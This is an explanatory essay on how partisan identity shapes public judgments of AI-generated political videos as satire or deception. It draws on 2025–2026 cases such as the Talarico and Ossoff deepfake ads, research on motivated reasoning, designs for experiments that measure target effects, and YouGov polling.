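# How partisan identity shapes public judgments of AI-generated political content

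## Political satire, deception and AI-generated media: the terms and the cases

Synthetic political media are images, audio or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that depict political figures or events. Campaigns, officeholders and private users all publish them, and audiences have to judge whether each one is fair ridicule or a harmful fabrication. Researchers study, among other things, whether people excuse a fake that hurts the other party but condemn a similar one that hurts their own.

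In autumn 2025, hours before a deadline for Congress to fund the government, President Donald Trump posted an AI video that drew opposing reactions. In the clip, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, stands silent in a sombrero and a moustache beside Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Speaking in a fabricated voice, Schumer says that "nobody likes Democrats anymore" and that the party hopes to win new voters by giving undocumented immigrants free health care. According to SAN's *Trump posts AI video falsely showing Schumer, Jeffries denigrating Democrats*, the clip soon had 23 million views on X. Jeffries called it racist and fake, while Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, called it "hilarious".

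Trump posted a second sombrero video the same week, and Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he found the videos "funny", as Axios' *Why Trump and Republicans keep sharing videos of Democrats in sombreros* reported. Reactions did not split entirely along party lines. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the video "wasn't my style", though he advised Jeffries to ignore it. Some critics objected to the insult and others to the falsehood, and a viewer could share one objection without the other. Juan Proaño, who heads the League of United Latin American Citizens, said Americans have used the costume to caricature Mexicans as lazy. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, objected to the use of AI "to distort a colleague's position".

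### What the terms mean

The Schumer and Jeffries halves of the video are both deepfakes, meaning synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, even though few viewers would take Jeffries's hat for real. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) uses the word only for realistic fakes, while Öhman's *Who are the targets of non-deceptive political deepfakes?* uses it as the common name for synthetic media in general. Some synthetic political media contain no deepfake in the sense defined above. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) reports that the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York in 2026, released an AI ad in which the Tooth Fairy cannot afford to leave children money in "Kathy Hochul's New York". The ad attacks a real governor through an imaginary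 character.

Satire is ridicule or exaggeration that makes a critical point and that its maker intends the audience to recognize as not literal. Deception is content that is meant to make people believe something false, or that is likely to do so whatever its maker intended. Content can therefore be both, as when a joke sincerely meant as satire fools a large part of its audience.

The poster is the person, campaign or account that makes or publishes the content. The target is the politician, party or group that the content shows in a bad light. Öhman instead uses "targets" for the people whose faces or voices a maker has used. These are usually the same people, but not always. No face in the Trump video represents Mexicans, but Proaño reads the video as targeting them too.

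Partisan identity is a person's sense of belonging to a political party, as distinct from their views on policy. It is hard to tell which of the two explains someone's reaction to a single clip. A Republican might laugh at the fake Schumer out of loyalty to Trump's side, or because they already believed that Democrats had shut down the government to pay for immigrants' health care. Republicans were seriously making that claim at the time, and Democratic leaders denied it.

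### Four questions inside one verdict

Someone who calls an AI-generated video "fine" or "disgraceful" may be judging whether it is real, what the poster intended, whether it is morally acceptable, or whether a platform or a court should be allowed to remove it. Studies often blur these questions. Asking respondents whether a clip is "misleading" combines fact and intention, and asking whether it is "harmful" doesn't show whether they want anything done about it.

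A viewer's answer to one question does not settle the others, as four imaginary viewers of the Trump video show. The first knows that the voice is fake, takes the clip as a joke, finds it acceptable and would leave it up. The second also takes it as a joke, but finds a joke that mocks Mexicans unacceptable and wants it removed. The third thinks Trump meant people to believe it and condemns him for that, but would leave it up because voters ought to see what a president posts. The fourth takes the voice for a leaked recording and thinks the leak was fair, but wants the clip removed because it contains swearing and children use the platform.

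The question "is it real?" can mean whether Schumer spoke those words, which he did not, or whether they describe what Democrats wanted. A viewer can know that the clip is fabricated and still think it true in substance.

The choice between "satire" and "deception" also has legal consequences. State laws on political deepfakes generally permit satire and parody, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, and courts have overturned laws in California and Hawaii that lacked such an exemption. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign's AI ad that allegedly lacked the "materially deceptive" label, and the Republican replied that it was satire. People accused of posting deceptive content therefore have a reason to call it satire even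 if they didn't intend it that way.

### Realistic and unrealistic fakes

One way to avoid the dispute over labels is to sort fakes by features a coder can observe. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) uses two: whether the content is realistic and whether it shows its subject favourably. The study classified a sample of 70 items from the 2024 US presidential election, drawn from Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database.

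| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | "Glowfakes", 10.1%: a politician gives a powerful speech that never took place | "Darkfakes", 11.6%: a fabricated affair or inflammatory remark |
| Unrealistic | "Fanfakes", 43.5%: a candidate as a Marvel superhero | "Foefakes", 34.8%: an opponent as Darth Vader |

(The percentages fit counts of 7, 8, 30 and 24. Those add up to 69, so one item seems to have dropped out.)

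Fewer than one in eight of the items were realistic attacks, which are what most people picture when they hear "deepfake". More than half were favourable. A favourable fake has no target unless it also disparages someone, so only the unfavourable 46.4% are clearly relevant to whether viewers judge a fake less harshly when its target belongs to the other party.

This is a count of items in a database, so an item that ten people saw weighs as much as one that millions saw. Some items were made with traditional editing tools, so the set is slightly broader than AI-generated media. The count also predates the 2026 midterm campaign, in which the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI-generated ads by 11 October.

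A bigger difficulty is that Wack and colleagues infer intention from form. They describe foefakes as content that is not meant to deceive, which is a safe assumption about the Darth Vader example but a less safe one about Trump's video. That video pairs an absurd hat with a voice making an allegation that the poster's party wanted voters to believe. Because the scheme gives each item a single value for realism, it cannot rate the costume and the message separately.

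### Two hard cases from the 2026 midterms

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released an ad in March 2026 against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) reported it first, on 11 March. For most of the ad's 85 seconds, a lifelike AI-generated Talarico looks into the camera and reads from posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier about race, religion and transgender issues. PolitiFact confirmed that the posts were real and that the clips of him reading them were fabricated.

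The AI figure also comments between posts. In the NRSC's published transcript, it says "So true, so true" after a line calling radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and introduces another post with "Oh I love this one too!" In the CNN report *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, Dale found no evidence that Talarico had ever made these remarks. A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the ad contained "Talarico's real words" but had no comment on the additions.

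There is a decent case that the ad is satire. A narrator introduces it as a "dramatic reading", the posts appear on screen, a hollow voice repeats phrases such as "white men", and a scream from a popular meme comes near the end. These details are from The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops*, which attacks the ad. The case for deception rests on how real the figure looks and how faint the label is. The words "AI GENERATED" sit in a bottom corner, and they are smallest and faintest while the figure is talking. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he missed them on first viewing. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, called the ad "intentionally designed to deceive voters".

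Neither label fits well, because most of what a fooled viewer would believe is true. Talarico did write the posts. The scene of him reading them aloud is false, and so, more importantly, is his self-congratulation. Farid objected that seeing a candidate read the posts "lands differently" from seeing the posts. But a satirist would also exaggerate a candidate's self-satisfaction, so the invented lines that make the ad false also make it look like mockery.

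Later ads against Talarico were easier to classify as satire or deception. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity showed him in a dress, singing a version of "Favorite Things" about transgender children. Few people would probably mistake that for real footage. The campaign of Ken Paxton, his Republican opponent, had an AI Talarico deliver real remarks with some wording changed and some context removed. A viewer who checked that ad would find that Talarico had said something similar, which may make the changes harder to notice.

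The other hard case comes from Georgia. On 10 November 2025 an X account of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman then running for the Senate, posted a video of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff. The campaign had animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait and given it a script. The AI Ossoff announces that he has voted to keep the government shut down, which the real Ossoff had done, but the reasons he gives are invented. He says he would not know whether this hurts farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram".

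Josh McKoon, chair of the Georgia Republican Party, told CBS News that the Collins campaign's deepfake ad of Senator Jon Ossoff was "clearly labeled as AI-generated satire" (*Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*). There is little evidence that the label included the word "satire". CBS and a fact-check by Duke (2025), *Video of Senator Jon Ossoff Saying He Voted To Keep Government Shutdown*, both describe a small notice that the video was made with AI, and neither mentions satire. Six months later, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns' fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026) described a disclaimer "marking it as a spoof", which may be the reporter's paraphrase. The exact wording remains unsettled, but most likely the label disclosed the use of AI without calling the ad satire, and the party added that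 description afterwards. Reuters quotes a label that includes the word, but it comes from a different ad, in which Paxton's campaign showed his primary rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman.

Many people will not have read the label, whatever its wording. To see it on a phone, a viewer had to open the video full screen and then clear away a caption, according to Patricia Murphy's Atlanta Journal-Constitution column *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025). Murphy heard of the ad from a friend who was incredulous that Ossoff would say such things. Labels also get lost when content moves elsewhere. A later NRSC ad against Ossoff, with AI sportscasters, had a small AI notice, but a Newsmax story about the ad the next day did not mention AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI is coming for your kids and votes. Georgia should act now* (2025) criticized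 that omission.

Brian Magerko, a professor of digital media at Georgia Tech, thought the Collins ad lacked a "wink". He said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *It's deepfake season. Here's how to spot AI in political ads* (2025) that parody "requires us to be in on it", and that this ad had been "presented as authentic". He also thought that anyone paying the slightest attention could see that AI had made it. These opinions are compatible, because a viewer can spot a fake (the first of the four questions) without recognising a joke (the second). But his view that the ad lacked a wink is open to dispute. The Instagram line is a joke by any ordinary standard, and Murphy found the script so over the top that she could not be sure whether it was authentic. Exaggeration can signal parody, but only weakly when the face and voice seem official and the viewer already suspects the senator of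 being out of touch.

The Collins campaign told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was "embracing new tactics and strategies" for reaching voters, and did not defend itself by claiming satire. Some of the sharpest mockery came from within Collins's own party. An aide to Derek Dooley, a rival for the Republican nomination, said that Collins was "shooting himself in the foot" (*Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in*, 2025).

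In the sombrero, Talarico and Ossoff cases, Republicans posted content targeting Democrats. Democrats make such content too. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has posted an AI video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. But Dale judged much of Newsom's AI content to be clearly fake and satirical, so it is not closely comparable to the ad showing a lifelike Talarico reading his own posts. A Democrat who condemns the Talarico ad and laughs at the handcuffs video may be favouring their party or responding to the difference in realism.

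## Why the target could change the verdict, and how a study can test it

Party loyalty is only one possible reason for a Democrat to condemn the Talarico ad and laugh at Newsom's video of Trump officials in handcuffs. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several others, and some of them involve no unfairness. They all lead people to judge a fake less harshly when it targets the other side, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to find cases where they lead to different judgments.

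### Protecting one's own party

In motivated reasoning, a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they handle the evidence, even if they mean to be fair. A Democrat who sees the Collins ad and wants Ossoff to look good might search for the AI label, notice how hard it is to find and conclude that the campaign hid it. If the same ad attacked a Republican, the same person might spot the label, accept it and stop looking. They would call the first ad deception and the second satire, and feel they had judged both fairly.

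Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024), in *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, describe how partisans robustly favour their own group in what they seek out and believe. It is much harder to show whether motivation causes this. In the two usual experiments, researchers either describe the same methods but vary whether the conclusion is welcome, or present the same information but vary whether the source is friendly or hostile. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that these experiments vary more than motivation. For example, a person may trust a friendly source more because they sincerely think it is usually right.

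Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, got around this problem by varying when participants learned which answer helped their side. The order of the facts should not affect the final view of someone who only wants the right answer, but it can affect someone with a motive, who reads everything after that point in light of what helps their side. In one experiment, participants learned whether members of their own party or the other party endorsed a real ballot proposition, either before or after reading reasons for and against it. Endorsements from their own party swayed them heavily, but no more when they came first. A second experiment left parties out and told participants to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more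 likely than those arguing against it to say they would vote for it. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

Ballot propositions with support in both parties provoke less feeling than a clip mocking a party leader, so the null result may not carry over to AI clips. Other findings are also mixed. Little and Nunnari describe an experiment by Thaler in which participants gave their best guess at a figure and then received a message that the truth was higher or lower. The message gave no clue about whether its source was reliable, but participants tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. Still, the result about arguing suggests that a person rating a clip in a survey may be less biased than a senator defending it to reporters.

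If motivated reasoning explains the leniency, the verdict should depend on whether viewers know the target's party while they weigh the evidence. A researcher could name the politician to some people before showing them the script, the label and the poster's explanation, and to others only afterwards. Under the other explanations, there is no obvious reason for the two groups to differ.

### Enjoying a joke at the other side's expense

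Viewers may also excuse a clip because they found it funny. *Satire without borders* (Boukes and LaMarre, 2023) sets out the main theories of humour. Disposition theory holds that people enjoy humour more when they dislike its target. Superiority theory attributes the pleasure to comparing oneself favourably with the person mocked. Benign-violation theory holds that a joke must break a norm in a way that still feels harmless. Peter McGraw, director of the Humor Research Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, explained in CU Boulder Today's *Why we laugh—or lash out—at political jokes* (2025) that a violation is easier to see as harmless when its victim is a stranger or an adversary. Schumer is an adversary to many Republicans, while Proaño, who saw the sombrero as a caricature of Mexicans, had less distance from it.

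These theories are about laughter. People who laugh at a clip may plausibly go on to judge it as satire that nobody should mind, since they have direct evidence that it works as a joke, but the theories do not establish this.

On this account, the viewer's feelings about the individual matter more than the party label. A Republican who can't stand a particular Republican senator should enjoy seeing him mocked. *Humiliate My Enemies or Mock My Friends?*, an experiment with 269 people, found that appreciation of political parody depended on the combination of viewers' attitudes and the type of humour. A thesis, *Why disparagement humor is funny*, varied the target between Joe Biden and the people of Florida, which lets researchers ask whether dislike has the same effect when the target is not a politician. The account also implies that leniency should disappear when there is no joke. For example,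 a deadpan fabricated confession gives an opponent's enemies nothing to laugh at, though it may please them in other ways.

Boukes and LaMarre's own experiment is a reason not to take this for granted. They showed 492 people in the Netherlands and the United States one of two clips from a Dutch satire show. One mocked only the United States, by describing the National Rifle Association as a disease, and the other mocked both countries. They expected Americans to react worst to the one-sided clip. Instead, it lowered positive emotions and raised negative ones in both audiences, so the Dutch did not get extra pleasure from a joke that spared them. This result may not carry over to American partisans, because many Democrats and Republicans dislike each other, whereas the Dutch have no particular reason to dislike Americans.

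### Excusing a falsehood for its deeper truth

A viewer can know that a clip is fabricated, find it unfunny and still excuse it. Effron and Helgason (2022), in *The Moral Psychology of Misinformation*, distinguish believing a falsehood from condoning it, which means knowing it is false but excusing it morally. Their main example is the claim by Sean Spicer, Trump's press secretary, that the 2017 inauguration drew the largest crowd in history. Among Americans who knew the claim was false, Trump's supporters thought it was less unethical to make than his opponents did.

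They offer two explanations. Partisans may hold their own side to a lower standard. Or they may judge a falsehood by its gist. The gist of Spicer's claim was that Trump was very popular, which a supporter could believe while knowing the crowd figure was wrong. Similarly, a viewer who accepts the gist of the fake Schumer's remarks about immigrants' health care may treat the invented quotation as a minor fault.

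The gist explanation has a testable consequence that the others lack. Anything that makes the gist seem truer should soften the moral verdict, even if people remain just as sure that the statement itself is false. Effron and Helgason report studies in which participants imagined how a falsehood could have been true, or might become true. Participants could still tell fact from fiction about as well as before, but they condemned the falsehood less, especially when it suited their politics. For example, someone who imagines that guns might one day kill 500 Americans a day still does not believe that they do now. But the general idea that guns kill many people seems truer, so stating the false figure seems less wrong.

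Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, go further, to cases in which voters admire the falsehood. They distinguish two sorts of lie. Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky was a "special-access lie", about facts he was in a position to know and the public was not. A person who tells this sort of lie hopes nobody will find out, and so shows a kind of respect for the rule that politicians should tell the truth. Spicer's crowd claim was close to a "common-knowledge lie", which breaks that rule openly because the listeners know the claim is false and know that the speaker knows.

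Open rule-breaking offends people who think the political system is basically fair. Others think that the establishment does not govern on their behalf, or that it favours newcomers over groups like theirs. Hahl and colleagues call this a crisis of legitimacy. People in this position may see a politician who defies the establishment's rules and accepts its scorn as their authentic champion who speaks a deeper truth. Partisanship alone is not enough. In their experiments, a lying candidate seemed authentic to his own group only when the scenario included such a crisis. *When Truth Trumps Facts* (Kim, Hahl and others, 2024) extends the argument to real voters and reports that supporters of both parties gave explicit moral justifications for politicians' flagrantly false statements.

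Hahl and colleagues wrote about candidates' lies, so applying their theory to AI clips is an extension. If the theory does apply, an obvious fake could win more approval than a subtle one. Motivated reasoning predicts the opposite. As Hahl and colleagues note, people adopt the interpretation that suits them only if it plausibly fits the facts, so a clip that could be either satire or deception leaves the most room for bias. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying how blatant the fake is. Hiding who posted the clip could also distinguish them, since an anonymous account has no standing with the establishment to sacrifice.

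### Disagreement without bias

Two people can weigh the same clip fairly and reach different verdicts because they started with different beliefs. Suppose a Republican sees a 50% chance that Ossoff really said he has only seen a farm on Instagram, and a Democrat sees a 10% chance. Both judge that a clip as lifelike as the Collins ad is three times as likely to appear if he made the remark as if he didn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their starting odds by three. The Republican goes from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75% confident that the clip is real, and the Democrat goes from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%, which leaves them 50 points apart.

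Differences in what people have seen may explain such beliefs, though probably not completely. Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes a study that concluded that beliefs depend on more than the facts people encounter. If starting beliefs do explain the verdicts, viewers should accept content that seems plausible to them even when it hurts their party. For example, a Republican who thinks a certain Republican congressman is a loudmouth should fall for a fake of him ranting.

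Suspicion of one side can also be accurate. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) flagged as deepfakes 9.2% of the election images shared by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those shared by left-leaning accounts, although most of the fakes they detected were benign or non-political. A Canadian who knew this could reasonably be a little more wary of images from right-leaning accounts, whatever their own politics. Because this wariness is about the poster, it should disappear when viewers do not know who posted the image.

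Repetition could also produce a partisan difference. Effron and Helgason report that people condemn a false headline less once they have seen it before, because their anger fades, and that this holds whether or not the headline suits their politics. But people mostly see falsehoods that favour their own side. A Republican who has scrolled past the sombrero videos twenty times may condemn them less than a Democrat who saw one on the news, purely because of exposure.

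Finally, Democrats and Republicans may object to different things. McGraw says that liberals tend to care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity. Buie, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Where's your sense of humor?*, tested how political identity affects reactions to memes that violate different moral principles. Someone who objects to the sombrero as an ethnic caricature should object just as much if the man wearing it is a Republican.

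### The target effect

Researchers cannot separate these possibilities with a single clip. At minimum, they need an experiment that recruits viewers from both parties, uses comparable clips, and randomly assigns each viewer to see either a Democrat or a Republican as the target. Otherwise, viewers' own feeds and habits would determine what they saw.

The target effect for a party is the share of its members who call a clip deceptive when it hits their own side, minus the share who do so when it hits the other side. Here is an example with invented figures:

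| Share calling the clip deceptive | Target is a Democrat | Target is a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic viewers | 70% | 40% |
| Republican viewers | 40% | 70% |

The target effect is 30 points (70 − 40) for both Democrats and Republicans, which is mirror-image bias.

Now suppose that a pollster had asked only about the clip targeting a Democrat, as a poll about the sombrero video would. The result would be 70% of Democrats against 40% of Republicans, a partisan gap of 30 points. Several quite different publics would give exactly that answer:

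| Pattern | Democrats, Democratic target | Republicans, Democratic target | Democrats, Republican target | Republicans, Republican target | Democrats' target effect | Republicans' target effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-image bias | 70% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 30 | 30 |
| Bias among Democrats only | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30 | 0 |
| Bias among Republicans only | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 30 |
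| Difference in strictness | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Democrats judge fakes more harshly than Republicans do, whoever the target is. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, call the corresponding difference over removing false content a preference gap. They distinguish it from party promotion, the wish to leave up falsehoods that help one's own side.

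The arithmetic behind the table is short. If a party's strictness is the average of its two percentages, then:

gap over the clip targeting a Democrat = (Democrats' strictness − Republicans' strictness) + half the sum of the two target effects

When a clip targets a Democrat, the gap between the parties' verdicts is their difference in strictness plus the effect of partisan bias. That is 0 + 30 for mirror-image bias, 15 + 15 for either one-sided pattern, and 30 + 0 for strictness. When the clip targets a Republican, the bias term is subtracted. A researcher who averaged over both clips would therefore measure only the difference in strictness, and would find no gap between two equally biased parties.

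Researchers can't safely assume one of these patterns in advance. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined earlier experiments on liberals and conservatives and concluded that both groups are biased. *Partisan or Principled?* (2025), which covers two experiments with 2,352 people, found that Democrats and Republicans both tend to tolerate violations of democratic norms that help their own party, but not always equally.

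Detecting a difference between the parties also takes a large sample. With 1,000 viewers spread evenly over the four cells and percentages around 50, the margin of error is about 9 points for the target effect in each party and about 12 for the difference between the two effects. A study of that size could find a clear effect in one party but not in the other even if the true effects were the same.

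In the table, "bias" describes only a pattern in the numbers. Tappin and colleagues' objection applies here too, because replacing Schumer with Mike Johnson changes both the politician's party and what viewers know about him. A target effect shows that the verdict depends on whose politician it is, but explaining why requires further tests, such as varying the order of information or how blatant the fake is.

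### Where the comparison goes wrong

Outside the laboratory, the person posting a video usually changes along with its target. Trump posts videos of Democrats and Newsom posts videos of Trump, so a Republican who excuses the sombrero video may do so out of dislike for Schumer or trust in Trump. McGraw says that the same line can get the benefit of the doubt when it comes from one's own side and sound like an attack when it comes from the other. Primary campaigns are a useful exception because the poster and the target share a party, as when Paxton's campaign mocked Cornyn.

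Appel and colleagues avoid the problem by telling respondents only that "someone" had shared a headline, although respondents can still guess which side that person was on. Szászi (2020), in *Political humor effects and partisan humor bias*, measured the two influences separately in a survey of 796 people. He varied the target in hostile political memes, and varied the party of the person telling the joke in jokes that had nothing to do with politics. However, trust in a joke-teller from one's own party might matter more when the joke is an attack. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, study how people judge different uses of AI in campaigns, including deceptive ones, and how those uses affect opinions of the party responsible. Because the party being judged is the one that posted the content, their study addresses a different question.

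No two real clips are equivalent either. Suppose both parties have a true target effect of 15 points, but the clip targeting a Democrat is more misleading, which raises the share calling it deceptive by 15 points in both parties. The Democrats' measured effect rises to 30 and the Republicans' falls to 0, so equal bias in both parties looks like bias among Democrats alone. The sum of the two effects is still 30, because the clip's extra deceptiveness adds to one and subtracts from the other. Unequal clips therefore do little to weaken the claim that partisans are biased overall, but they greatly weaken any claim that one party is more biased.

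Researchers can reduce the problem by using many items. Appel and colleagues used 18 false headlines, nine favouring each party, and tested them beforehand for political slant and for how worrying they seemed, but conceded that the headlines might still differ in other ways. Giving two politicians the same script keeps the wording constant, but the words can be more plausible from one than from the other. The Instagram line would make little sense from a senator who grew up on a farm. Hahl and colleagues avoid this problem most completely. They invented a college election over a campus alcohol ban and assigned participants to one side or the other, so that people on opposite sides judged the same candidate making the same statement. This design is less realistic, since people don't care about an invented student election as much as they care about their party.

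People who mistake a fake for real footage will not call it deceptive, so a lenient verdict may also reflect mistaken belief rather than tolerance. For example, 100 Republicans might see a fake clip of a Democrat, which 30 of them think is real, while another 100 see a fake clip of a Republican, which 10 think is real. If 60% of those who know the clip is fake call it deceptive in each group, that makes 42 people in the first group and 54 in the second. The target effect is 12 points, even though the people who recognised the fakes were equally strict with both.

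Effron and Helgason address this by studying falsehoods that fact-checkers had clearly identified and examining the moral judgments of people who knew they were false. Appel and colleagues told respondents that fact-checkers had found each headline false, but some respondents rated headlines accurate anyway, so they repeated the analysis with only those who accepted that the headlines were false. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces a milder problem, because the excluded respondents may differ between the parties. For example, a Republican who accepts that a flattering story about Republicans is false may be more fair-minded than the average Republican.

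## What opinion polls show

Pollsters have not randomly varied whose politician an AI clip attacks, so opinion polls cannot directly measure how the target's party affects people's judgments. Their advantage is that they can ask a roughly representative sample about videos politicians actually posted or practices campaigns actually use.

### Three of Trump's AI videos

In the most detailed poll, YouGov (2025) showed three of Trump's AI videos to 1,091 US adult citizens between 20 and 22 October 2025. In one, Trump flies a fighter jet and drops sewage on protesters. In another, Barack Obama is arrested in the Oval Office and sent to prison. The third shows an imaginary Gaza with a golden statue of Trump and a Trump hotel. After each video, respondents said whether they approved of Trump posting it.

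| Video | Everyone: approve / disapprove | Democrats: disapprove | Independents: disapprove | Republicans: approve / disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | 19% / 70% | 96% | 72% | 42% / 43% |
| Obama's arrest | 21% / 69% | 95% | 73% | 48% / 38% |
| Gaza | 20% / 66% | 93% | 71% | 45% / 35% |

The margin of error is about 4 points for the whole sample and probably around 7 for Republicans alone. Republicans split evenly over the jet video, and their 10-point leads for approval of the other two are only suggestive given that margin. Even so, more than a third of Republicans disapproved of each video, which is a lot of dissent from a president of their own party.

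Respondents also picked adjectives from a list. Republicans chose "funny" most often for the jet video (43%), and almost the same share approved of it. The humour theories would predict this, although the Republicans who found the video funny may not be the same ones who approved of it. Among all respondents, the most common choice for each video was "unpresidential", at 60% for the jet, 58% for Obama's arrest and 52% for Gaza.

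Before showing the videos, YouGov asked respondents whether they had already seen them. Half of Democrats had seen the jet video, compared with 30% of Republicans, and Democrats were also more likely to have seen the Obama video (21% to 14%) and the Gaza video (26% to 13%). This is evidence against one innocent explanation for partisan leniency, that people see their own side's fakes so often that their anger fades. Republicans could still have been more used to these videos if the smaller share who had seen them had seen them many times, but that seems unlikely.

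### Loyalty to the poster or hostility to the target

In the table, Democrats' disapproval exceeded Republicans' by 58 points for the Gaza video, 57 for Obama's arrest and 53 for the jet. Republican willingness to excuse fakes that hurt Democrats does not easily explain these gaps, because the Gaza video mocks no Democrat. It is closer to what Wack and colleagues call a fanfake, an unrealistic and flattering fake. If hostility to the target were driving the parties apart, the Gaza video should have produced the smallest gap, not the largest.

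The formula for the gap between the parties, given earlier, needs another term here. Let the poster effect be the change in one group's verdict when only the poster's party changes. When a Republican posts a clip that targets a Democrat:

gap = (Democrats' strictness − Republicans' strictness) + half the sum of the two target effects + half the sum of the two poster effects

The target term is zero for the Gaza video, so strictness and the poster must account for all 58 points. For the Obama video, strictness, the poster and the target add up to 57 points. Taken literally, this means that having Obama as the target added nothing.

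The poll results could reflect a real effect of whom a video targets, but loyalty to the person who posted it could explain them just as well. Democrats' disapproval of the Gaza video was already 93%, so it could hardly have been much higher for the Obama video. The parties also already disagreed about the war in Gaza, which could have widened the gap between them on that video without any loyalty to Trump. Republicans had room to react differently to the two videos, but their approval exceeded their disapproval by 10 points for both.

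YouGov's question may have led respondents to focus on Trump, since it asked about his decision to post the Obama video and not about the video alone. The word "unpresidential" also concerns a president's conduct, so it would not fit the same video made by a comedian.

The poll also did not test whether people could tell satire from deception. Few viewers would believe that Trump had dropped sewage on a crowd, and the adjectives YouGov reported were about taste, humour and dignity. The poll does not show how Republicans would judge a realistic fake such as the Talarico ad.

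### No mirror poll

A pollster could test whether Republicans were excusing Trump or excusing this kind of content by showing people similar AI videos from a Democrat. No published poll appears to have done so. Newsom would be the obvious choice, since his team spent the summer of 2025 imitating Trump's online style. *Democrats dig in with a new type of campaign against Trump*, a University of Portsmouth blog post, describes one AI image of Newsom wearing a crown on the cover of Time and another of a muscular Newsom holding the American flag.

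The closest substitute for a poll on this topic is YouGov's *Gavin Newsom and Donald Trump Social Media* (2025), a survey of 1,135 adult citizens from 4 to 8 September. YouGov asked whether each man's social media posts were appropriate, without mentioning AI. The table gives the share who called them usually or always inappropriate, first among all respondents and then excluding those who answered "not sure".

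| | Newsom's posts | Trump's posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Democrats | 5% | 87% | 82 points |
| All Republicans | 49% | 9% | 40 points |
| Democrats with an opinion | 7% | 96% | 89 points |
| Republicans with an opinion | 84% | 12% | 72 points |

Among people with an opinion, both parties are very lenient toward their own party's politician and very harsh on the other. This pattern doesn't isolate the effect of who posted, because the target changes too and the two men's posts may not be equally offensive. In the raw figures, Democrats seem twice as partisan as Republicans, mostly because 41% of Republicans were not sure about Newsom's posts, which many of them never saw.

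YouGov also asked whether it was acceptable in general for politicians to make fun of their opponents. According to YouGov's *What do Americans think of Trump's and Newsom's social media*, 54% of Democrats said it was unacceptable, and the figure for Republicans in the tables was 44%. Far fewer objected to their own side's posts (5% of Democrats to Newsom's and 9% of Republicans to Trump's), although mockery was a large part of what both men were known for. Some Democrats may not have known what Newsom was posting, as 24% said they never saw his content.

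Opinions of Newsom's posts probably depend partly on whether people know what is in them. A Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,690 adults taken a few days earlier, and reported in *Gavin Newsom leads 2028 Democratic primary field* (2025), first told respondents that Newsom's team was satirising Trump by imitating his all-caps style, mocking his looks and masculinity, and accusing him of cheating to win. After that description, 43% disapproved and 33% approved. In the September survey, only 24% had called his posts inappropriate. The questions and samples differ, but the gap suggests that many people who answered "not sure" had never seen the posts and might have disliked them. More respondents to the Yahoo poll disapproved of Trump's own use of social media (52%), and fewer approved (29%).

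### Voters on AI in campaigns

Other pollsters, and Jungherr and colleagues in their survey, have asked about campaign practices instead of particular clips, and have found almost universal condemnation of deceptive uses of AI. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) Foundation, which belongs to the industry's trade association, commissioned a survey of 1,568 likely voters in 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, reported that 95% thought it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to create a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 93% still thought so if the campaign disclosed the use of AI. Somewhat fewer objected to a campaign cloning its own candidate's voice (84% undisclosed, 80% disclosed), and far fewer objected to AI-written fundraising emails and texts (51% and 46%).

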